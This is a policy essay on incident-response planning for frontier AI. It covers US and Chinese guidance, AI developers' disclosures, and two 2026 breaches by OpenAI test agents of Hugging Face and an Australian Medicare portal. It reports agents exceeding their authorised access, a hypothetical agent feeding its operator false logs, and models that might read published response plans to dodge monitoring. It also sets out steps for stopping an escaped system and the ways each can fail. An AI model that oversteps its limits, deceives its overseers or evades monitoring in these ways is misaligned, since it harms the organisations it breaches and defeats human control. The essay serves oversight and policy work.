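On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary guidance that comes much closer to describing an incident response plan. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. It covers the AI agents that companies are training and testing now.

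NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone is hurt. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions does not count, because the agencies treat its actions as instructed. The document also defines a near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

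The agencies want developers to adopt a control policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, and systems that enforce it automatically. Developers should also build ways to block or stop an agent quickly, agree on how to score an incident's severity, and rehearse detection, response, recovery and reporting. Affected outsiders should have a way to tell the developer. The emphasis on automation reflects a warning from participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop that agents might fail faster than people could react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

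If something goes wrong, developers should preserve the evidence, shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should have shutdown policies for cases where monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting, they should check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying what the agent did. They should also write a review.

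The last three of the ten practices concern disclosure, and lawyers set them out in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A developer should:

- notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders;
- make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tell NIST and NSA about control incidents and near-misses;
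- share details with the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

All of this disclosure happens after an incident. The agencies do not ask developers to publish the control policy or the results of drills beforehand. A company could follow all ten practices and the public might still know nothing about its plan until an agent had escaped, and perhaps learn little even then. The agencies suggest using independent auditors, who could examine the controls without publishing them. This is close to the case for restricting plans to people who can judge them, except that the developer chooses the auditors and no regulator has to approve the result.

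The National Law Review article predicts that courts will treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable behaviour, even though they are voluntary. It also suggests that companies consider having their legal advisers direct incident investigations and reviews so that the findings can stay confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but an injured outsider might then struggle to get the document that explains what went wrong.

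The co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies wrote for AI laboratories and neglected the companies whose systems an escaped agent might enter. Mitiga sells security to such companies, so he has an interest in the argument, and the agencies do tell developers to warn those companies. But he is right that the guidance gives them little help with what to do after the warning.

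NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces plans to update the agency's general guidelines on computer security incidents and to do further work on the responsibilities of developers, companies that deploy models, and users. MeriTalk reports that NIST may add a separate part on misuse and malfunction, since an AI system can cause harm without anyone breaking into it.

### China's emergency planning for AI

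China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent, according to Zhang and colleagues. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services.

The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including model tampering and cyberattacks that use AI. They follow the same four phases as China's law on other emergencies: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Companies should prepare for incidents, monitor continuously, respond quickly, and assess their own performance afterwards.

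A separate recommended standard from April 2025 directs developers to make plans for security emergencies. Many public services must also register with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch. Chinese regulators therefore have a chance to stop a company before it offers a model to the public, a chance that California regulators do not get under SB 53. Zhang and colleagues caution that the Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

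They want China to go further and require frameworks like California's as a condition of registration. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. Eight of the twenty signatories from all countries had not published one.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that such frameworks mainly serve the first two of the four phases, and compare their interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The other two phases, response and recovery, need separate arrangements. The same applies in California and Europe, where a reader can learn a lot from a framework about how a company hopes to avoid a disaster but very little about what it would do in one.

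### How prepared governments are

A company's plan will probably rely on government help at some point, and many governments do not seem ready to give it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, November 2026) compares 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It places each country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D, on each of 22 indicators, and describes tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

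The emergency response indicator is based on six yes-or-no questions about whether a country has an emergency plan that covers AI, has arrangements for co-ordination between agencies, has run exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, has handled real AI incidents, has carried out reviews afterwards, and has records of recovery. To reach tier A, a country needs the plan, an exercise or a real response, and at least one of the arrangements for co-ordination, review or recovery.

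| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 of 24 |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40%, or 9 or 10 countries |
| Sharing warnings across borders and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near-misses | 6 of 24 |
| Controls on deployment, including powers to suspend or withdraw a system | 5 of 24 |

Governments seem better at monitoring for problems than at responding to them, perhaps because setting up a monitoring office is easier than getting several agencies to act together at short notice.

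The share of countries with an emergency plan for AI could be higher than 40%, because a country that has a plan but has never used or rehearsed it would fall below the top two tiers. A country in the top tier may never have held an exercise, because handling a real incident counts instead, and that incident might have been quite small.

The comparison is generous in crediting France, Germany and Italy with EU rules. It can also count state laws, so California's SB 53 may have helped the United States. But it uses only public evidence, and it warns that failing to find an arrangement does not mean none exists. A government that kept an excellent plan secret would score badly.

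## What AI developers disclose, and what the 2026 incidents showed

AI developers publish a good deal about how they try to prevent a disaster, but much less about how they would respond to one. The fullest comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and grades the leading AI companies about twice a year. Its staff collect public documents and survey each company, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. Although the institute isn't neutral, the companies write their own survey answers. In October 2025 it organised an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

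The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies and used evidence up to 8 November of that year. Its survey asked which of these a company had in place for an AI emergency:

- the ability to return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past year;
- the ability to tighten a model's safeguards or switch off particular functions, such as web browsing, also tested in the past year;
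- at least one full live drill in the past year;
- a formal written plan with a threshold for starting it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster;
- a 24-hour communication protocol with the relevant government agencies, and contacts there for each kind of risk.

An inspector might ask much the same questions about the Kelderby works' valves, night shift and line to the fire service. The survey did not cover whether anyone outside the company could read the plan.

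### Having a plan, saying so and publishing it

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked all five items, but the Future of Life Institute noted that the company had not made any such plan public. Outsiders therefore know that Z.ai claims to have an incident commander, but not what would lead the commander to activate the plan or what the company rehearsed in its drill. They cannot judge how good the plan is.

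OpenAI ticked none of the five items and wrote its own answer. It said it had formal incident response plans for key areas of its operations, including protocols for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. It also said it could roll back a model or restrict its functions worldwide. As an example, it cited its withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, which is useful evidence that the rollback worked outside a test. OpenAI's answer did not mention two of the five items, a live drill and a protocol for contacting governments, though it may have had both.

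Anthropic referred the institute to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, and to its transparency web pages. Google DeepMind and xAI returned the survey, but the index shows no answer to this question from either. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not return the survey.

The Future of Life Institute also searched public documents for each company's framework for reporting serious incidents. It found no information for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. This measure covers reporting after an event, so a company could do badly on it and still have a good response plan. For the Chinese companies, the institute cited national rules on reporting unlawful content and misuse, but acknowledged that these do not deal directly with catastrophes.

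A good plan makes a company better prepared even if the company tells no one about it. If the company says it has a plan, regulators and reporters at least know what to ask for. But outsiders can't find mistakes in a plan they haven't read, and they couldn't have found any from Z.ai's or OpenAI's survey answers.

### What developers had published by the summer of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's next *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and used evidence up to 3 June. Z.ai ticked all five items again, and OpenAI gave almost the same answer as before. The survey tables may not be fully reliable, because a passage about Google's Gemini model appears under OpenAI's name in the answer to another question.

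| Developer | Survey answer on emergency response | Commitments to notify authorities that the institute found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Referred to its published documents | An incident commander and a response team; reports by the legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | Has formal plans, thresholds, response leads and on-call staff | No written duty to tell anyone that a model has exceeded its own risk limit |
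| Google DeepMind | None shown | Aims to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk |
| Meta | None shown | Summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, "as appropriate" |
| xAI | Did not return the survey | None found |
| Z.ai | Has all five items | Says its policy requires it to tell a regulator that a model has exceeded its own risk limit; national rules on unlawful content and misuse also apply |

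Anthropic had changed the most. The February 2026 version of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the institute cites, describes how the company would identify a possible incident and decide whether it counts as one under Californian or European law. Staff would notify an "AI Incident Commander", a team of specialists would assemble, and Anthropic would report to the authorities by the legal deadline. The institute had found nothing of this kind for its previous edition. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, is probably part of the reason for the change.

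The commander is identified by post and not by name, which matters little because British law lets a chemical site identify its emergency staff in the same way. The institute does not report whether the commander can stop a model at night without anyone else's approval, and that matters more.

OpenAI's entry in the last column comes from a survey question about a model that testing shows to exceed the company's own limit for acceptable risk. The institute listed the answer as "No policy" under the heading of government notification, but it does not show that OpenAI had no policy for telling people about incidents. The answer is still surprising, because Z.ai told the institute that its policy requires it to inform a regulator in that situation.

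Google DeepMind's commitment also applies to models that reach a level of capability posing an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In that case, the company says, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this would help with safety. The company could share nothing without breaking that promise. A forum post, *all the labs ai safety plans 2025 edition*, quotes an earlier passage saying that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve "the response plan". The passage does not describe what the plan would contain.

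Meta's framework adds that, after a major incident involving a model, the company would publish a review by updating its preparedness report on that model. xAI has said it aims for "public transparency" about its risk management, but the institute found no commitment to notify any government.

Several of these promises would apply when a company discovers that it has built something dangerous, before anything has gone wrong. At Kelderby, the equivalent would be a letter telling the council that the works now stores twice as much chlorine. The council would also want a telephone call when the chlorine leaks. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the think tank RAND, found a similar gap. Developers' frameworks did not agree on how to escalate a risk, and there was no clear threshold for starting an emergency response to a loss of control.

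Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed, through the Frontier Model Forum, to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum said in February 2026 that its members had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what. This sharing may well make the members safer, but Hugging Face and the Australian government both needed a warning that summer and could not have relied on an agreement among the developers.

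### Rehearsals behind closed doors

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 9 October, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected something major within six to twelve months.

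OpenAI was the only company to comment on the record. A spokesperson said that it "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it did not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The report does not include the date of any exercise, a list of participants or any faults they found.

It is also unclear how much of this was emergency planning in the usual sense. According to Curi, the work included testing worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. A company could prepare very well for the political aftermath without learning whether its night staff can stop a model. Retellings can easily lose this distinction. For example, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly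 planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes companies "building contingency plans". OpenAI's phrase "discuss and work through" suggests tabletop exercises, although it may cover live drills too.

In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, brought government and industry together at Microsoft's offices in Virginia to rehearse an attack involving AI. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA did not disclose the scenario, and called this standard practice. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* does give the purpose of the exercises, which was to provide lessons for a playbook on handling AI security incidents jointly. It adds that a second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

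Other organisers have published more. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) presents the findings of three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet ministers facing a simulated AI crisis. Publishing was probably easier for them than it would be for a developer, because a crisis invented for ministers need not reveal a weakness in any company's controls. Still, OpenAI could say how often it holds exercises and how many of the faults it has fixed, without revealing much to an attacker.

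### The Hugging Face breach

Neither edition of the index covers the two incidents that tested OpenAI's arrangements for warning other people. The first became known in July 2026, six weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data for other developers, to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face itself detected the intruder, contained it and announced the incident on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that AI agents it had been testing were probably responsible. It acknowledged this publicly the next day in a blog post and a message from its chief executive, Sam Altman, as Common Dreams reported. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own.

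The public therefore heard about the incident from the victim five days before it heard from OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it had identified the agents as its own. Its plans failed before that point, because it did not identify them until a week after the attack ended. A promise to notify victims immediately would not have helped during that week, since OpenAI did not yet know its agents were involved.

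OpenAI has since disclosed more about how it responds. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), staff now get an alert when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is more informative than anything in OpenAI's survey answers because it includes a trigger, a time limit and a rule for cases of doubt. Outsiders can question each of these, for example by asking how much damage an agent could do in 30 minutes.

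OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the team would have had a warning by about 10 July instead of finding out on 20 July. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the incident, when it already knew what the monitoring should have caught. The number of false alarms and the results of surprise drills would be better evidence. According to Axios, Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether its monitoring can spot sabotage than into shutting systems down automatically.

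### The Medicare portal

The second incident happened earlier but took longer to become public. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files, some of them not public, on an Australian government website for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by e-mail to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*.

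Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the way the notice was given, and said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Altman. A public mailbox is a poor way to report a break-in because the person who opens it may be a clerk who handles questions about statistics and could easily mistake a message about an escaped AI agent for a hoax.

OpenAI found the Medicare access only because it was reviewing its records after the Hugging Face breach. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said that the review covered 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and that AI flagged material for people to examine. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruder in July, OpenAI might have found the Medicare access much later or not at all.

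The size of the review helps explain why OpenAI did not find the access until August, but it explains less about why Australia had to wait until September. Lehane acknowledged that "we should have been a lot faster". OpenAI is now working with the Australian government on recommendations for formal reporting arrangements, which would make up only a small part of an incident response plan.

### Singapore's request

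On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and co-ordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share incident details immediately. He wanted governments to understand events as they happened.

Lehane replied two days later that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. He did not commit OpenAI to a number of hours or days, and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a deadline. He added that OpenAI would support rules on reporting, ideally leading to international standards like those for reporting software vulnerabilities.

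The two sides may mean different things by "immediately", even though they seem to agree. Shanmugam wants to be told while an incident is under way, whereas OpenAI counts from when it feels sure. A company could take three weeks to become confident, call within the hour, and still keep Lehane's promise. By contrast, the night supervisor at Kelderby calls the fire service when the gas alarm sounds, before she knows which hose has failed.

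Lehane made a fair point that some governments want a thorough analysis, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". Early warnings can also be wrong, and a ministry that received one for every anomaly in a log would soon stop reading them. But OpenAI could provide both speed and thoroughness by sending a short notice marked as unconfirmed, then a full account when it has one. The first notice could identify the system the agent seems to have entered, when it did so, and whom to call, without estimating the damage. Oil companies and officials got into trouble in 2010 for giving early figures for the Gulf spill, but nobody would have blamed them for reporting the spill without figures.

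OpenAI also lets affected organisations decide whether it names them. If they decline to be named, it publishes a general account of what it found and did. This is considerate to a victim that is still repairing its systems, but less helpful to people whose data the victim holds. A government department that wanted to avoid embarrassment could use the option to keep citizens from learning that it was affected.

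That same week, Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that covers technical exchanges on incident response, among other subjects. The agreement could be the start of a plan shared in advance if the exchanges include telephone numbers and deadlines as well as research.

### Which delays a shared plan could have shortened

The delays in both incidents can be roughly estimated, and OpenAI might have shortened some of them by agreeing a plan beforehand with governments and with companies such as Hugging Face. The Medicare figures are ranges because only the months of the access and the discovery are public.

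| Delay | Length | Could a plan shared in advance have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: end of the attack until OpenAI identified its agents | 7 days | Perhaps by several days |
| Hugging Face: identification until OpenAI's public statement | 1 day | Hardly |
| Hugging Face: public statement until the full reports | 36 days | Probably not by much |
| Medicare: access until discovery | About 1 to 3 months | Not by itself |
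| Medicare: discovery until notice | 10 to 40 days | Yes, to a day or two |
| Medicare: arrival in the mailbox until someone responsible read it | Not public | Yes, to minutes |

A plan would most obviously have reduced the delay between discovery and notice in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had agreed to tell a government within two days of an employee confirming that an agent had reached non-public files, Australia would have heard in August or, at the latest, in the first days of September. It could then have closed the hole, checked what else was exposed and decided what to tell the public. No law clearly required faster notice, since California's deadlines apply mainly to incidents in which someone is hurt.

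The mailbox problem would have been even easier to avoid, although the Australian government would have had to give OpenAI a duty officer's phone number. Each government would need to name an office that answers day and night, and each developer would need to keep an up-to-date list of those offices. The list itself wouldn't have to be public. It would be enough for citizens to know that it exists and when someone last tested it.

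During the week in July, the useful part of a plan would have been a way for victims to reach developers, because a company that finds an unfamiliar AI agent in its systems may not know whose it is. If every large developer had had a number to call and a duty to search its own records when someone called, Hugging Face could have asked all of them on 13 July. OpenAI might then have identified its agents on 14 or 15 July, or it might have searched and found nothing, because a search depends on good records and on people who know what to look for. American agencies did not ask developers to provide such a channel until October.

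To discover the Medicare access sooner, OpenAI needed monitoring that detected in June what its agent was doing. A contact list would not have sped up the discovery, and a response plan could have helped only indirectly, by prompting someone to ask an awkward question. A reader who had seen OpenAI's plan in May could have asked how long the company would take to notice that an agent had entered someone else's computers. For this agent, the true answer was about two months, but OpenAI might not have known that and could have given a much more reassuring answer in good faith, as BP did about its skimmers.

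OpenAI could have given Australia and Hugging Face the telephone numbers and deadlines they needed without making the plan public. Publishing the deadlines would have added some pressure to meet them, because Australian journalists could have checked whether OpenAI did. Publishing the telephone numbers would also have let organisations that no developer had thought to contact, such as a state health department or a small hosting company, find out in advance whom to call.

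Even a good list goes out of date, and the company and the government could each assume the other is maintaining it. OpenAI could check the list with little effort by sending every government on it an unannounced test message twice a year, at an inconvenient hour, and recording how long a person takes to reply.

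## Whether the industrial model fits frontier AI

An AI developer could fairly easily copy a chemical works' duty roster, but it is less clear that the rest of industrial emergency planning would suit frontier AI. The planners at Kelderby assume that they can identify who is in danger, that those people can protect themselves if told how, that publishing the plan won't make an accident worse, and that a public authority can act outside the site.

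Whether this holds for AI depends on what has gone wrong. In misuse, a person gets a model to help with an attack. In a loss of control, an AI system operates outside anyone's control. In a service suspension, a developer or a government switches a model off, and the people who relied on it must manage without it.

### Who is in danger

Planners at Kelderby use a map of how far the gas could travel to decide where to put the sirens and who should get a leaflet. Nobody can draw such a map for an escaped AI agent. In 2026 OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face and an Australian government website, and knowing OpenAI's location would not have helped anyone predict either target. Even the place where the agent is running may be hard to find. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a hypothetical mid-sized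 firm that adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending the firm false logs. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the places that could run it are more numerous, smaller and less visible.

Working out who depends on a model is easier. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that, to be sure of complying, the company had to disable both for every customer. Anthropic had a list of those customers, whereas the Kelderby council has no list of the people in town on a given afternoon. But the customer list leaves out indirect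 users. A hospital may buy scheduling software without knowing which model it runs on, so someone would have to ask the software company to pass the warning on.

The response itself would endanger some people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the ways of containing an escaped AI system into three classes. Class 0 restricts nothing larger than a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the internet. Class 2 means cutting off power or production on a large scale, which Gruetzemacher thinks could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. He would use each class only once the incident threatened about as much damage as the shutdown would do, though he admits the lines between the classes are blurry.

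A power company knows which homes it would cut off, so officials could map the harm from a shutdown even if they couldn't predict where the AI system would turn up. For misuse, they could sometimes use existing emergency plans. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, health authorities would have to trace and treat the victims much as they would in any other outbreak.

### What people could do with advance knowledge

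Instructions to shelter indoors work well in a leaflet because anyone can follow them at once, and the sheltering is usually over in hours. A hospital that loses an AI model has a harder job. Suppose the hospital that serves Kelderby uses a model to sort chest scans by urgency, and the model disappears on a Friday evening, as Fable 5 did. The staff need to have worked out months before which tasks depend on the model, who will sort the scans by hand over the weekend, and how many days they can keep that up.

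They might have to do this for some time. McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that Anthropic restored the models after 19 days, and customers who used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer. According to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report from am.ee, Anthropic told users that existing Fable 5 sessions would end in an error and new sessions would run on the customer's default model or on Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model.

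Automatic replacement with another model is convenient for someone drafting an e-mail, but a hospital that had tested its scan sorting on only one model might prefer an error, because a different model could rank the scans wrongly without anyone noticing. The hospital would want to know in advance which of these the developer will do, and the developer could publish that rule without helping an attacker.

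Customers may also have to clean up after an agent that has stopped. The Gulf News opinion piece *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Switching off the agent may not cancel the payment, just as closing the valve at Kelderby doesn't bring back the escaped gas. Many companies are probably not ready for this. A 2026 RAND paper cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies expanding their use of AI said they had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

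Households could do much less. Water, a torch and some cash would help if a cyberattack cut off the power or the banks, but that is the usual advice for a storm, and nobody needs to read an AI company's plan to follow it. There may be nothing useful a family could do if people lost control of an AI system. Sceptics of publication can fairly say that telling people about a danger they can't act on will mainly frighten them.

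The best reply is that officials act differently if the public is prepared. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will hesitate to order a drastic shutdown unless they are confident the country can survive it. He would therefore strengthen supplies of food, medicine and power beforehand. Governments would have to do this, but voters could press for it if they knew the plan for a serious incident included switching off the internet.

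### Whether publication weakens the plan

An attacker who reads an AI developer's plan has some advantages over one who reads a chemical plant's plan. He can try to get round a model's safeguards repeatedly, from anywhere, and with very little effort, whereas someone who attacks a chlorine tank will probably get one chance. If the plan says what kind of activity sets off an alert, he can adjust his next attempt to stay below that threshold.

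On the other hand, published details about AI monitoring should go out of date sooner than details about the Kelderby works, because a developer can change its monitoring in a week and the works can't easily move its tank. Developers also disclose some safeguards already. Anthropic has told customers that it keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. An attacker learns from this that Anthropic looks for such attempts, but not what it would detect.

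A further difference from chlorine is that an AI system might read the plan meant to contain it. Developers train models largely on public text, and many agents can search the web. RAND warned in 2025 that models may behave differently in tests than in use. A capable system that had read which signs its developer monitors might be able to avoid showing them. Nobody seems to have documented a system using a published response plan this way, but the possibility is a good reason to keep monitoring details out of public documents. Keeping them off the internet would not be enough if the developer's own agents could open the company's internal files.

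Gruetzemacher's argument supports disclosure instead. He thinks credible preparations to contain a system might deter it from trying to escape, but only if it knows about them. He also prefers safeguards that rest on physical limits, such as a manual power switch that no software can override and that still works on a system that has read about it.

The deterrence argument is speculative because it assumes that an AI system would calculate its chances and give up if they were poor. The system might instead wait or hide its intentions better. The argument for physical safeguards is more convincing, and it suggests a rough test for what to publish. If a safeguard works only while it is secret, the developer should keep it secret and look for a better one.

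### Who could stop the system

British councils write the off-site emergency plans for hazardous industrial sites, but they don't operate the equipment there. Stopping an AI system and protecting people from it are likewise different jobs, and most proposals for AI concern stopping the system. Colgan and colleagues list six steps for stopping an escaped system, in order, and explain why each might fail.

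| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Switch off the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
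| 4. Shut the data centre | Data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Make others cut its internet connections | Internet companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| 6. Cut its electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it going, or it uses computers abroad |

The June suspension shows that an outside authority can act very fast at the third step. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

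But Anthropic controlled the switch and obeyed the law. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped tomorrow and had to be stopped by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly and legally. They would probably have to go to court first. Backup power also kept data centres running when the grid connection failed in two recent cases. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in an obvious catastrophe, so the researchers worry more about a moderately dangerous system in a known building, where nobody feels entitled to break the rules.

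California may soon be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency under recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November 2026, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when a company refused to act. Large developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models, which goes well beyond the disclosure that legislators dropped from SB 53. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

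This would strengthen the third step, but an order to the developer would not reach copies running on someone else's computers and would not apply abroad. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for its own "kill switch". One objection, given in the headline, is that systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. Gruetzemacher thinks no single country could contain a widely distributed system without either getting help from other countries or violating their sovereignty.

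### Who would look after everyone else

RAND divides the work on loss of control between companies and governments. Developers would prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system and train staff to know when to raise the alarm. Governments would agree on a definition of loss of control, consider making incident reports compulsory and track large computing resources. This resembles Britain's division between operator and council, but a council also has to assign practical tasks such as closing roads and collecting children.

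*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an American study, had already examined whether a warning would reach anyone able to act on it. It considered three hypothetical crises: a loss of control, the theft of a model's weights, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues found it plausible that a junior official would hear of a dangerous system and not know whom to tell, or that a senior official would not understand why it mattered. They proposed a federal office for AI emergencies, a hotline with trained staff, regular drills, and inspectors based inside AI companies, as in nuclear power stations. The office's plans would include triggers and contact details for developers and the companies that supply their computing power.

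Their account of federal powers is now out of date because it relied on reporting duties in a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The gap they described may well have persisted. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan still left open questions about how agencies would carry it out and under what authority.

California's Office of Emergency Services is probably the closest equivalent to an off-site authority for AI. Developers already have to send it incident reports and summaries of their risks. In August 2026 the Governor of California (2026) announced a programme to help local governments and operators of critical infrastructure detect and respond to cyber incidents, and the Office's director said the programme would help the Office share information and respond faster. The Office could therefore receive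 a report from a developer and warn a water company, but nobody has yet told it to write a plan for doing so.

An AI plan could specify who warns hospitals, which services get help first, and which foreign governments to call. It couldn't include a fallback for every hospital, and wouldn't need to. Its most useful part might be a warning to other countries, like the one Irish off-site plans must include. Chatham House suggests that international organisations prepare procedures they can start within their own mandates, without waiting for states to agree. It gives the example of extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

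### Limiting emergency powers in advance

An authority strong enough to stop an AI system could also abuse its power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that legislatures should set limits before the first AI emergency. Many state laws let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators wrote many of these laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but often included any "man-made" event that threatens life or property.

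During the COVID-19 pandemic, limits on governors' emergency powers came after governors had used those powers and the argument over them had become partisan. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

The Cato Institute would require objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, before a governor could declare an AI emergency. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need new evidence and another vote, and the law would list the powers that applied to AI.

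Supporters of strong powers will object that an AI emergency could be over in hours. The Cato Institute replies that a governor could still act in the first hours. The legislative vote would not prevent this, but the need for findings might, because an independent body could take days to examine records that only the company holds. Legislators could let the governor act on a provisional finding and require a full finding before they vote.

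The June order shows why the evidence matters. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described only a narrow way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders had no finding to check its account against. Anthropic still said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

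California's proposal includes some of these limits. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. A judge is probably a better check than a vote on an order against one company, because a judge can examine the evidence about that model. The legislature is better placed to decide whether a wider emergency should continue. On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted that neither California's proposal nor the new ones in Congress had become law.

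### Models that nobody can recall

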